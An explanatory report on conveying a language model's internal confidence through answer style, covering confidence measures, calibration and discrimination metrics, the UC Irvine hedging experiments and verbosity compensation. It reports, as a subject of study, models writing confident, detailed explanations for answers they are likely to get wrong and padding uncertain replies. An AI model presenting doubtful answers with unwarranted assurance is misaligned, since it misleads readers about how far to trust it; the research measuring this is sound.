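# Matching the style of AI answers to the model's internal confidence

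## Internal confidence, conveyed confidence and the gap between them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities bear on whether an answer is right, but the finished prose mostly leaves them out. Confidence-matched style is an attempt to convey this missing information through wording that sounds surer when the model's own probability of being right is high and less sure when it is low.

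The cancer drug sotorasib targets one mutant form of the KRAS protein, G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" repeatedly under identical instructions. Sometimes it correctly answered G12C, and sometimes it answered G12D, a different mutation. The two replies differ by a single letter, and nothing in the tone or precision of the wrong one would warn a reader. Most readers ask once and see one reply, so they would miss the uncertainty that asking ten times would have revealed.

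Internal confidence is the probability of being right that an observer can read from the model itself. Conveyed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, and reader confidence is the probability a reader gives to the answer being correct after reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much internal and reader confidence can differ, using a toy question whose correct option is A. The model picks C with an internal confidence of 0.46 and writes an explanation. After reading it, the reader is 95% sure that C is right.

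### Reading confidence from the model

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the letters A to D as the next token, and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$c_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

If a model gives four answer letters raw probabilities of 0.45, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09, and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, rescaling the four to sum to 1 gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models of the time gave trustworthy probabilities when the prompt listed the options with letters. Without that list, the probability of one correct answer is split among its paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The rescaled probabilities also only compare the listed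 options with each other, and when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above", both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities fell.

For free text, the crudest measure of the model's internal confidence is the average probability of the tokens in its answer, which *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses as a baseline. This average mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about how to phrase it.

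Kadavath and colleagues got around this by turning an open question into a closed one. The model writes an answer, then receives the question again together with that answer and two options, true and false. Internal confidence is the share of probability that falls on "true":

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}$$

Without worked examples in the prompt, the values clustered around 50% and predicted accuracy poorly, but with twenty examples they predicted it reasonably well. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. Steyvers and colleagues used a version of the method to measure GPT-4o mini's internal confidence in short trivia answers.

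The remaining method is to ask again and count. If a model gives *M* fresh answers to the same question, its confidence in the original answer *o* is the share that agree with it:

$$c(o) = \frac{\text{number of fresh answers that agree with } o}{M}$$

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* uses ten samples to measure internal confidence. If four of ten fresh replies to the sotorasib question name G12D, a G12D answer has an internal confidence of 0.4, however firm it sounds. Counting the replies that agree is difficult because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in one cluster when each implies the other, then compute the entropy of the clusters, a measure of spread that is zero when every reply means the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw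 fifty samples, reduce each to a short standard answer, and take the share of the most common one, so thirty-five replies of "Paris" give a confidence of 0.7.

Counting how often repeated answers agree doesn't require token probabilities, which companies do not always expose, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses errors a model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception in training will repeat it ten times out of ten and score a perfect 1.

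One could also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply ("I am 70% sure") is part of the wording and may not match any of the figures above. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), a review of the field, reports that measures taken from token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. (The review calls the token measures "implicit", but they are unrelated to the implicit cues discussed below.) Stated numbers are also coarse. In tests described in *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), over 75% of the ratings that leading models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values.

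### Implicit cues and explicit hedges

An explicit hedge states uncertainty in words or as a number, such as "I am not sure", "possibly" or "60% confident". An implicit cue suggests a degree of confidence without stating it. Length, tone, detail and specificity all do this, because people who write at length and in detail about something usually know about it.

Inferring knowledge from a confident style can fail badly with a language model, although a person who writes precisely and without hedging has probably looked the subject up. Farquhar and colleagues quote several replies from Llama 2 Chat 70B to a question about STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. One reply described it as a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway that inhibits the mTORC1 and mTORC2 complexes. Others gave it roles in the cytoskeleton, meiotic recombination and lipid metabolism. Each reply is as precise as a textbook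 entry, and none contains a hedge.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 participants that varied the detail and confidence of AI answers independently. It defined detail by the number of citations, separate facts and statistics in an answer, and confidence by the presence of hedging words such as "might" or definitive ones such as "clearly" and "proven". Participants rated a claim on a slider, read an AI answer with one of six combinations of detail and confidence, and rated the claim again. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident answers also shifted the strength of people's beliefs, but reversed fewer of them.

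This evidence concerns both kinds of signal and suggests that detail persuades even when the wording hedges a little. The experiment measured movement toward the AI's position, so it does not show whether readers ended up closer to the truth. The two kinds of signal also overlap somewhat, since "clearly" states certainty but most people would call it a matter of tone. As a side effect of hedging, participants moved against the AI's position more often, and in many of those cases they had misread which side the answer was on.

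A confidence-matched style is a rule that takes an internal confidence *p* and returns a wording. Steyvers and colleagues use about the simplest rule possible, with two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{unsure} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{somewhat sure} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{sure} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

The three wordings open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", so they convey confidence mainly through explicit hedges. The same rule could instead convey it implicitly, through how specific the answer is. At high confidence the model would name KRAS G12C as the drug's target, and at low confidence it would write only that the drug acts on a mutant form of KRAS. Either way, the wording for a higher *p* should never sound less sure than the wording for a lower one. The rule matches the wording to the model's confidence rather than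 to the facts. Faithful uncertainty, a stricter standard, applies the same idea to each claim.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether such a rule works depends on whether one wants readers' confidence to be calibrated, to discriminate between right and wrong answers, or both. Confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the answers that readers give a 70% chance of being correct are correct, and likewise for other levels. It discriminates if readers are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

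The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*. A score of zero is perfect. The measure ignores the sign of the error, so overconfidence and underconfidence count equally. The bins are a weak point. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) objects that the result can change a good deal with the analyst's fairly arbitrary choice of bins.

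For discrimination the measure is the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

The index *i* runs over right answers and *j* over wrong ones, *C* is the confidence, and *I* is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Steyvers and colleagues leave out the term that counts each tie as half. The term matters here because a style with three levels often produces ties. Without it, a reader who gave every answer the same number would score 0 instead of 0.5.

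In this example, a model gives ten answers. Five have an internal confidence of 0.8, and four of those are right. The other five have an internal confidence of 0.4, and two of those are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the model's ECE is 0. The six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs (four right answers at 0.8 against three wrong ones at 0.4), the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

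If all ten answers sound equally assured, a reader might give each of them a 0.85 probability of being right. Six of the ten are right, so the reader's ECE is 0.25, and the AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Another reader sees the answers in a confidence-matched style and gives the two groups 0.8 and 0.5. This reader trusts the weaker group a little too much, with an ECE of 0.05, but ranks the answers in the same order as the model and so gets the same AUC as the model.

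| Who assigns the probabilities | Stronger five | Weaker five | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Reader of uniformly assured answers | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Reader of confidence-matched answers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Reader who knows only the overall accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row is a warning that calibration alone is not enough. Someone who has learned that the model is right six times in ten, and answers 0.6 every time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a weather example. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is one who predicts 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, but only the second helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

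The ECE can also change while the AUC stays the same. Squaring the model's confidences in the example, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, raises the ECE from 0 to 0.20 but leaves the AUC at 0.71, because the order has not changed. Real interventions can also change one measure and barely affect the other. When Kadavath and colleagues added worked examples to the true-or-false prompt, the gain was mainly in calibration.

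The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination in a single number. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues write it as a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. That last term is 0.24 for the ten answers above, regardless of who judges them. The reader who always says 0.85 has a penalty of 0.0625 and no credit, for a score of about 0.30. The reader of confidence-matched answers has a penalty of 0.005 and a credit of 0.04, for a score of 0.205, close to the model's own 0.20.

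The perception gap is how much worse reader confidence does than internal confidence on these measures. For the reader of answers that all sound equally sure, the calibration gap is 0.25 and the discrimination gap is 0.21. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar kind of gap in real readers, whose AUCs were about 0.6 with default explanations, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models.

Comparing such gaps between models takes care. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that when every answer gets the same confidence *q*, the ECE is the distance between *q* and the model's accuracy. The reader who always says 0.85 would look perfectly calibrated with a model that is right 85% of the time, without having learned anything about any single answer. Yang and colleagues studied models' confidence and found that the model that looked better calibrated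 often lost its lead once they controlled for accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to readers. As models improve, readers who trust out of habit will look better calibrated on ECE, and only the AUC will show that they still can't pick out the errors.

### The ceiling on what style can transmit

In the worked example, the reader of confidence-matched answers had the same AUC as the model, and no choice of wording could have raised the reader's AUC further. If internal confidence is calibrated, style depends only on internal confidence, and the reader judges only by style, then the reader's AUC cannot exceed the model's.

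To see why, suppose we accept answers one by one, from the most trusted to the least. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, the one in "area under the curve", plots the share of right answers accepted so far against the share of wrong ones. The best order starts with the answers most likely to be right. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the lemma to prove that no score computed from the same information has a higher curve, at any point, than the true probability. If internal confidence is calibrated, it is the true probability given that information. Reader confidence is computed from wording that came from internal confidence, so in that case the reader's curve can't rise above the model's. Random variation in the wording doesn't help, because it is unrelated to whether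 the answer is right.

The reader's AUC can easily fall below the ceiling set by the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model gives thirty answers in three groups of ten, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gets nine, six and three right. The model's AUC is 0.78. If its style has only two levels and words the upper two groups alike, the reader's AUC is at most 0.71. Finer levels would recover the loss only if readers could tell them apart.

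The limit applies only to discrimination, so a reader can still be better calibrated than the model. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 for a group of answers that are right 80% of the time, and 0.6 for a group that are right 40% of the time. A reader who has learned to discount what the model writes can settle on 0.8 and 0.4. The AUC ceiling requires only that higher internal confidence always goes with higher accuracy, not full calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the model is more often right on some questions where its confidence is lower, a reader who has noticed the pattern could exceed the ceiling.

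Readers can also judge an answer by its content as well as its style. They may know the subject, or spot a step in the explanation that doesn't follow. The ceiling doesn't apply to these judgements, so it most limits people who ask about things they know little about.

The method used to read internal confidence limits how well an answer's style can signal whether the answer is correct. Across thirty combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.790 for the entropy of meaning clusters and 0.698 for P(True), so a style based on P(True) would have had the lower limit. The models dated from around 2023 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the order may differ for current models.

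The calibration assumption does not always hold. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of confidence measured by agreement. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models with further training to follow instructions were not, and were typically overconfident. On mathematics, reasoning step by step before answering worsened the calibration of both kinds of model. Chatbots have had this further training and many reason before they answer, so anyone building a style rule for one has to measure its calibration first.

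## Choosing an explanation style by token probability: the UC Irvine experiments

If readers misjudge answers because the wording hides the model's internal confidence, wording that reveals it should help them. Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested this with 301 participants and three models, then with another 81 participants and less formulaic hedges. Nearly all their evidence concerns explicit hedges. They also varied one implicit cue, the length of the explanation, but never matched it to the model's confidence.

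### The questions and the nine styles

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 first answered all 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose 57 subjects range from high-school to professional level. The researchers then selected 350 questions for each model, 35 from each of ten topics, so that the model's internal confidence would be spread roughly evenly between 0.2 and 1. For open-ended questions, they ran GPT-4o on 5,000 items from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and selected 336 in a similar way.

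The even spread meant that participants saw many low-confidence answers. It also made the questions harder than a normal sample. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the whole benchmark but 55% of the selection, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 63%.

Each participant in the multiple-choice experiments saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation. For each question, they estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct, then chose their own answer with the model's help. In Experiment 1 they read default explanations. To produce these, the researchers gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer.

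Experiment 2 combined three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure, sure) with three lengths to make nine styles. The prompt for the long "not sure" style instructed the model to say at the start that it was not sure of its answer and to explain why. The prompt for the short style added an instruction to use as few words as possible. The shortest style was only a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". In an earlier version of the study, which had 240 participants and did not include the shortest style, GPT-3.5's long explanations averaged 770 characters and its short ones 227.

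In one chemistry question, GPT-3.5 had to pick which of four compounds was misnamed. The right choice was AlBr3, which was listed as "aluminum tribromide" instead of aluminum bromide. GPT-3.5 chose Fe(NO3)3, which was correctly listed as iron(III) nitrate. Its default explanation sounds like a textbook, but it corrects the name "iron(II) nitrate", which isn't in the question. When prompted to sound somewhat sure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the compound should be called iron(III) nitrite. When prompted to sound unsure, it wrote that iron(III) nitrate is a correct name, which is true but contradicts its answer.

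So the prompts changed the argument as well as the expressed confidence. In one physics question, the model correctly answered A, but the short unsure explanation began by doubting A and ended by declaring D correct. Readers who distrusted these explanations may have been reacting to the reasons against the answer as much as to the words "I am not sure".

### Readers' responses to hedges and length

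Hedges greatly lowered readers' confidence in the answers. In the earlier version of the study, readers gave answers with default explanations an average probability of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.52 and 0.48 for answers with "not sure" explanations. "Somewhat sure" fell between "not sure" and "sure". Participants agreed moderately about which styles sounded more certain. The typical correlation between two participants' average ratings of the nine styles was about 0.55 in the multiple-choice experiments and 0.34 in the trivia experiment.

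The researchers varied explanation length separately from stated confidence, so the effect of length is evidence about an implicit cue. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. Both are near chance, probably because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to internal confidence, so wrong answers were as likely as right ones to begin with "I am sure". Even so, if the extra text had helped readers spot errors, the long explanations should have had the higher AUC. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of accuracy.

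It is less clear how much of this effect comes from length. The earlier version compared only long explanations with short ones. In that version, length made no difference for GPT-3.5, and it mattered for PaLM 2 only in the "not sure" style. The later version had more participants and added the bare statements, so part of the effect may come from having any explanation at all.

### Applying the threshold rule

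The researchers applied the two-threshold rule after collecting judgements of every wording. They kept only the judgements where the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule would have chosen.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.75, and GPT-3.5's internal confidence in an answer is 0.70. The rule selects "somewhat sure", so the analysis keeps only the judgements of people who saw that wording, at any length. Because the three wordings appear equally often, about a third of the judgements remain, or roughly 13 of each participant's 40.

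To set the thresholds, the researchers searched a grid for the pair that gave the best combination of reader AUC and ECE, with ECE counting a third as much as AUC. The best pairs were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 would write "I am not sure" about an answer with an internal confidence of 0.6. Readers took the phrase to mean roughly a 50% chance, so it is best calibrated when used for answers that are right about half the time. The middle band is only ten points wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which makes their rules close to a choice between "sure" and "not sure".

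The table compares the models' internal confidence with reader confidence. The last two columns use only the judgements that the rule kept.

| Model and measure | Internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched styles (Experiment 2) | Readers, matched rewrites (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.158 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.678 |
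| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.195 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | – |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | – |

In Experiment 2, the matched styles closed about 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o. The calibration gap shrank by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o it disappeared, and readers were better calibrated than the model.

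To see how this happened, one needs to know the direction of the errors, which ECE ignores. Steyvers and colleagues also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each excess by the confidence itself:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(0,\ \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

GPT-4o's overconfidence error was only 0.008, so nearly all of its miscalibration was underconfidence. Readers of the default explanations had an overconfidence error of 0.084, which the matched styles cut to 0.008. Since the rule conveys only the model's broad level of confidence, readers did not have to copy its underconfident scores. For GPT-3.5, the matched styles halved readers' overconfidence error, from 0.220 to 0.107.

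In Experiment 3, the prompt supplied the default explanation and told the model to rewrite it as if it were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure. This gave more varied phrases, such as "based on my understanding" and "I am not entirely certain, but I believe". In the published examples, the argument for the answer stays almost the same across rewrites. Experiment 3 is therefore a cleaner test of wording than Experiment 2, and its gains were about as large. Readers therefore don't seem to need the counterarguments that the unsure styles in Experiment 2 often supplied.

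The rewrites still depend on explicit hedges at the lower confidence levels, but some at the top level don't mention confidence. The "very sure" version of the iron nitrate explanation, for example, asserts the answer and conveys confidence by tone alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that tone from the effect of the hedges in the other versions.

### What the simulated matching can establish

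No participant saw only answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In Experiment 2, the researchers matched the two only in the analysis, although the university's press release, *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025), describes the experiment as if participants had read matched answers. Participants read "I am sure" on weak answers as often as on strong ones, so they could not have learned that the phrase meant anything. People who used a matched system for weeks might come to rely on its hedges more than these participants did, or might stop noticing them.

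The improvement in AUC was also partly predictable. Readers lower their estimates by about 25 points when they see "not sure", and internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so adding the phrase to low-confidence answers is almost bound to raise the readers' AUC. The experiment mainly contributes a measure of how strongly people respond to the phrase and how much their other reactions to the text weaken its effect. After matching, the readers' AUC was still 0.06 to 0.09 below the models'. Some of that gap comes from those other reactions, and some from reducing a continuous probability to three levels.

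The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same judgements they used to score them, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5 they also averaged over every pair of thresholds on the grid, and got an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203. More than half of the improvement over default explanations therefore remains without any fitting. The average includes useless pairs, such as those that label almost every answer "sure", so a sensible guess at the thresholds would probably do better. The evidence for a higher AUC was at least moderate for 52% of the pairs.

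How much people overestimate a model depends on the mix of questions. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. For GPT-4o's default explanations, the ECE was 0.165 and the accuracy was 63%, so readers' average confidence was at most about 0.80. The model was right on 85% of the full trivia sample, so readers who made the same estimates there would have slightly underestimated it on average. The discrimination gap is less affected by the mix of questions. GPT-4o's own AUC was higher on the full sample (0.85) than on the selected questions (0.78), so there would have been more information for the wording to convey.

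Another difficulty for the rule is that most answers to a normal mix of questions may land in the top band. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities above 80% were more common for correct answers than for wrong ones in every model tested. But GPT-4's typical token probability was 100%. Thresholds such as 0.65 and 0.75 would label nearly all of its answers "sure", so a developer would have to set them much higher or rescale the probabilities first.

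Participants' own answers did not become more accurate. In the earlier version of the study, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they switched, they were right 32% of the time, while the model had been right on 45% of those questions. Someone who learns that answer B is doubtful but knows no chemistry has little basis for choosing among the other three. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the model's answers (their AUC with GPT-3.5 was 0.600, against 0.579 for the others). The instructions told people to use their own knowledge and the model's response, so they couldn't look something up when they doubted an answer.

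Hedging has improved people's answers in other settings. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment, also on explicit hedges, in which 404 people answered medical questions. Those who saw expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, relied less on wrong answers and answered more accurately. Whether hedging improves decisions probably depends on whether readers have something better to rely on.

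Another drawback is that the system must prompt the model twice for each question, once for the answer and its probability and again for an explanation in the chosen style. Steyvers and colleagues leave a one-step version to future work, along with longer open-ended answers. An answer of several paragraphs can contain claims with very different probabilities, so a single opening phrase can't convey the model's confidence in all of them.

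They also did not apply the rule to length, although they had the data to do so. They could have ignored the hedges and kept the judgements where a high-confidence answer came with a long explanation or a low-confidence answer came with a bare statement. Since length affected reader confidence, this rule might narrow the gap somewhat using only an implicit cue. The data are public, so others could run this analysis.

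### Evidence from newer models

The researchers collected the GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answers between August 2023 and January 2024, and both models are now far behind the best available. No one seems to have directly replicated the matched styles with a current model. Several later experiments are relevant to the default explanations and to whether more text helps people find errors.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 308 people answers to difficult factual questions, with and without an explanation. The explanations came from GPT-4o, which the Irvine group also used. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in both conditions because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations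 also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to answer exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They gave the problems to five groups of 25 people who mostly could not solve them. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively, a one-sided explanation, the full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, and arguments for and against the answer. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments for and against.

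In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied length more directly. They showed 24 people GPT-5's analyses of 15 reasoning problems. The analyses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and in seven of them the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning intact.

These experiments asked for a yes-or-no judgement or an answer, not a probability, but their results can still go on the same scale. If people accept a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, and ties count as half, the AUC is

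$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

| Experiment | What people read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Answer only | 67% | 78% | 0.44 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.53 |
| | One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.58 |
| | Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.60 |
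| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.60 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Short analysis | 72% | 76% | 0.48 |
| | Medium analysis | 81% | 46% | 0.68 |
| | Long analysis | 80% | 69% | 0.55 |

In the DeepSeek experiment, readers who saw an explanation or the full reasoning had AUCs close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that the Irvine group measured for default explanations. This suggests that people are still only slightly better than chance at spotting errors in newer models' answers on subjects they don't know.

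Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format, which gives arguments for and against an answer, improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their own results, the full reasoning did just as well on AUC, because it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The two-sided format does have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters when a mistake has serious consequences. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

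In the GPT-5 experiment, people found errors most often in medium-length analyses, which doesn't fit a simple rule that longer text makes errors harder to spot. But only seven analyses contained errors, two or three at each length, so one obvious mistake could have produced the pattern. A planted conclusion that contradicts sound reasoning is also easier to notice than a natural error, which usually follows from the reasoning before it.

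*Trust Me on This* (2026) also found a preference for detail. Participants compared two answers of different quality to the same query, and many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. All this evidence concerns explanation, length and detail, and none of it involves wording tied to the model's confidence. Evidence from newer models therefore gives some support to the finding that default explanations inform readers poorly, but the finding that matched hedges help still rests on the three older models.

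### Why default explanations sound too sure

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model with fairly good internal confidence writes explanations that don't reflect it. One is that preference training teaches the model to write convincingly whether or not it is likely to be right, because people who compare explanations tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones.

The other hypothesis is that a model argues for an answer because it has already written it. Once the model has produced "The answer is B", that sentence becomes part of the text it continues. In human writing, explanations that follow such a sentence usually defend it, so the most likely continuation is an argument for B, even if the model gave B a probability of only 0.4 before writing it. The researchers compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to rate an option more highly after choosing it.

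*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports evidence that fits the second idea. Every model it tested gave an answer a higher probability of being right when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, and the extra confidence did not improve calibration. This also matters for choosing a style by P(True), as the Irvine group did with GPT-4o, because the thresholds would shift with how the prompt presents the answer.

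The Irvine experiments can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. Their default prompt also encourages a one-sided explanation, since it gives the model an answer and asks it to explain why. A better test would compare a model before and after preference training on the same questions, and have each version write its explanation before committing to an answer and again after. If preference training is the main cause, the version without it should sound less sure in either order. If commitment is the main cause, both versions should sound less sure when the explanation comes first.

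## Answer length runs the wrong way by default

The Irvine readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. This habit can mislead readers because models often write more when they are likely to be wrong. The evidence here concerns implicit cues, mainly length, except for one experiment on readers that also varied explicit hedges.

### Verbosity compensation

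In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) coined the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model told to be concise still writes an answer that could be shorter without losing meaning. They tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, none newer than 2024, on five sets of 410 to 500 questions. Four sets ask about long texts, such as research papers or whole film scripts, and the fifth turns MMLU questions into open-ended ones. Every correct answer is at most three tokens long, so they counted any longer reply as verbose.

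Every model wrote verbose replies on every dataset. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in 14% of its answers, and GPT-4o averaged 29%. The 50% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's figure for one dataset. One model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items. Another listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, though the answer was bunny costumes. Other replies repeated the question, or added details and formatting that nobody had requested.

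The score was recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, which if anything favours long replies. Concise replies still scored 12 points higher on average. The gap was 20 points on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, and 9 to 13 points on the other datasets. Concise replies scored higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o's average gap was 16 points, so the better models of the time still had the problem.

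On Qasper, GPT-4o was verbose 32% of the time, and its verbose replies scored 44, compared with 70 for its concise ones. A gap of this size makes length a weak signal of whether an answer is right. If we treat the scores as the share of right answers, ranking replies by brevity gives an AUC of about 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. A reader who judged only by length and trusted the verbose replies more would get an AUC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

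Zhang and colleagues also found that four models they checked were more uncertain when they wrote more, and they trace the link to the first token. Suppose the answer is 16.5, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first word whether or not it knows the answer. When the model is sure, "16.5" might get 0.6, so the model picks it. When it is unsure, that 0.6 is split among several numbers, none above 0.15, so the model picks "The" even though its probability is still 0.2. A reply can't end at "The", so the model keeps writing, often by restating the question. This explanation fits the examples in the paper, but it is based on a qualitative look at them, not an experiment.

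Their remedy is a cascade in which a weak model answers first and, if its reply is verbose, the system discards it and asks a stronger model. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, the share of verbose replies on Qasper fell to 17%, from 64% for Mistral and 32% for GPT-4o alone. Much of that drop comes from multiplying the two rates, since a verbose reply gets through only if both models produce one, and 64% of 32% is 20%. The cascade makes good use of length as an internal warning, but the reader still gets a short reply with no sign of how sure the stronger model was.

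### Length and correctness in newer models

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that answers with shorter traces are more likely to be right. For the 32-billion-parameter model OpenThinker2, trace length predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.73 over ten datasets. They attribute the signal to reasoning training, because length was a poor predictor of correctness in the same models before that training.

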